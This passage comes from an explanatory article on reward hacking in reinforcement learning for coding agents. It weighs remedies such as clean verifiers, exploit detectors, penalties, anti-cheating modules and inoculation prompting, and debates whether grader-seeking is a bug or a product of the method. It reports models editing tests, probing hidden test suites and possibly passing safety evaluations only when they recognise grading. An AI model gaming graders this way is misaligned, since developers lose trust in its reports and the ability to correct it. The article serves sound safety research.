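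### Variety may favour the grader

The usual fix for a narrow shortcut is more varied training, because a trick learned for one repository will fail in a thousand others. But figuring out what the grader checks works in all of them.

*Physics of RL* studies this question with a toy mathematical model. In this model, even if reasoning about the reward starts out very unlikely, it becomes dominant when training is varied enough. The variety needed depends on the initial probability of such reasoning, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

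An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trick specific to one environment starts out 1,000 times as likely as grader-seeking, and each update in which a strategy is rewarded multiplies its weight by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as likely. If the same 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick is rewarded in only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, while grader-seeking is rewarded in all of them and grows about 21,000-fold. Grader-seeking ends up nearly eight times as likely as any one trick.

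Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, strengthens this kind of argument with a quantitative framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against real training runs. It predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

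The prediction is awkward for developers, who have good reasons to want variety. But varied training doesn't have to produce a grader-seeker, because doing the task also works in every environment. Which strategy wins depends on how likely each was at the start and on how often doing the task earns less reward than grader-seeking would. Each exploitable verifier makes that shortfall more common.

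### Closing the route

The most direct remedy is to block the exploit. If the verifier runs its own clean copy of the tests after the agent submits, editing the copy in the container achieves nothing. Keeping reference solutions and test files out of the container, and restricting network access, removes the routes that GLM-5.2 used. An agent can still extract information from any feedback it gets. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal details of a hidden test suite. Hiding the tests therefore works best when the agent submits only once, which rules out tasks meant to teach it to respond to test results.

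Better verifiers also help. Z.ai had agents build many of the environments and graders for GLM-5.3, and each grader was built without access to the reference solution. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a grader's verdicts counted only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected both an untouched task and an unfinished one. These checks catch a grader that passes everything, but they don't test whether it rejects a solution designed to look finished, which training against the grader would eventually produce.

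### Catching the exploit

Developers can also let the exploit run and remove the reward when a detector catches it. If the detector catches 90% of exploits and sets their reward to zero, the exploit still earns 0.1 on average. That is less than honest attempts earn in the case of the empty-table bug, where they succeed 25% of the time, but more than they earn on any task that the policy solves honestly less than 10% of the time. Training will also favour whichever versions of the exploit the detector misses.

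A penalty of −1 for detected exploits would lower their average reward to −0.8, but it would also apply to honest attempts that the detector wrongly flags. If the detector flags 5% of honest attempts on a task with a 5% success rate, an honest attempt earns 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 = −0.0025 on average, so an agent would do better to submit nothing.

Z.ai's anti-cheating module for GLM-5.2 is designed to limit false alarms. A set of rules first flags suspicious actions, and a language model then judges whether each flagged action is an attempt to cheat. If it is, the module blocks that tool call and returns dummy data, and the episode continues. The agent can still reach an honest fix, and the verifier doesn't end up scoring an answer obtained by cheating. However, blocking removes the benefit of cheating without penalizing the attempt. If the agent goes on to pass honestly, an algorithm that assigns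 one advantage to the whole episode will reinforce the blocked call along with every other action. GLM-5.2's value model may reduce this effect by crediting steps separately. The published accounts don't report how many exploits the module catches.

Combining several reward sources works similarly, since an exploit has to get past all of them. Wang and colleagues' combination of database checks and a model judge, described earlier, mostly did better than either alone. But a second source can remove an undeserved reward without helping the policy learn to do the task, as happened with the visual judge in the drawing experiment.

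### Changing what the exploit means

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the exploit in place. The developer tells the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this task, then removes that statement before deploying the model.

The prompt affects what a model learns from a rewarded exploit, because training raises the probability of an action given its context, and the prompt is part of that context. If the prompt forbids tampering or doesn't mention it, every rewarded exploit also strengthens whatever in the model leads it to disregard what people want. If the prompt permits tampering, the same exploit is compatible with following instructions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar theoretical argument that a reward can only evaluate the behaviour and motives the model tries out, and may reinforce the motive together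 with the output.

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, this technique removed most of the wider misbehaviour, as did preventing the hacking or using more varied safety training. With this technique, however, the model still learned to hack. The technique doesn't improve the agent's work, since a policy that has learned to edit tests hasn't learned to fix bugs. It also requires the developer to know roughly which exploits to expect. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

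### A fault to repair, or a product of the method?

Developers who build environments tend to treat reward hacking as an ordinary bug. The OpenEnv maintainers describe a reward fault that was simple to repair. One of them, Sergio Paniego, trained a model to paint watercolours with code and found that whenever the renderer timed out or a scorer was unavailable, the attempt received a zero, as if the painting were bad. Paniego changed the code to return no score in those cases and left those attempts out of the group. If reward hacking is an ordinary bug, an exploitable test suite is the same sort of problem as a crashed scorer, and developers should look at the episodes, find the fault and fix it.

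The evidence partly supports them, since every exploit described above had an identifiable cause and people could block it once they had seen it. But nobody can read 800,000 generated environments, and the agents that find faults in them improve with each generation. GLM-5.2, for example, was more capable than GLM-5.1 and hacked more.

Højmark and colleagues argue instead that outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to produce grader-seeking, because keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. If they are right, closing exploits isn't enough. A grader-seeker that correctly anticipates a sound verifier will do the task and earn full reward, so the reward signal won't correct its grader-seeking. Penalising it when it misbehaves could just teach it what gets penalised in that setting. It would then also do well on safety evaluations, as long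 as it could tell it was being graded.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also takes that risk seriously. It treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives that training could favour, but considers it far from certain that any of them will arise, especially with inoculation prompting, which lets a well-behaved model earn nearly as much reward as a grader-seeker.

The two views differ on what should happen to a model trained with no exploits available. If reward hacking is a set of separate faults, the model should be no more sensitive to the grader than it was before training, but if grader-seeking comes from the training method, its sensitivity should still rise. The gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 results can't show which view is right, because they compare models trained to hack with models that had no further training. They lack a third model given the same amount of reinforcement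 learning in the same environments with the exploits closed.
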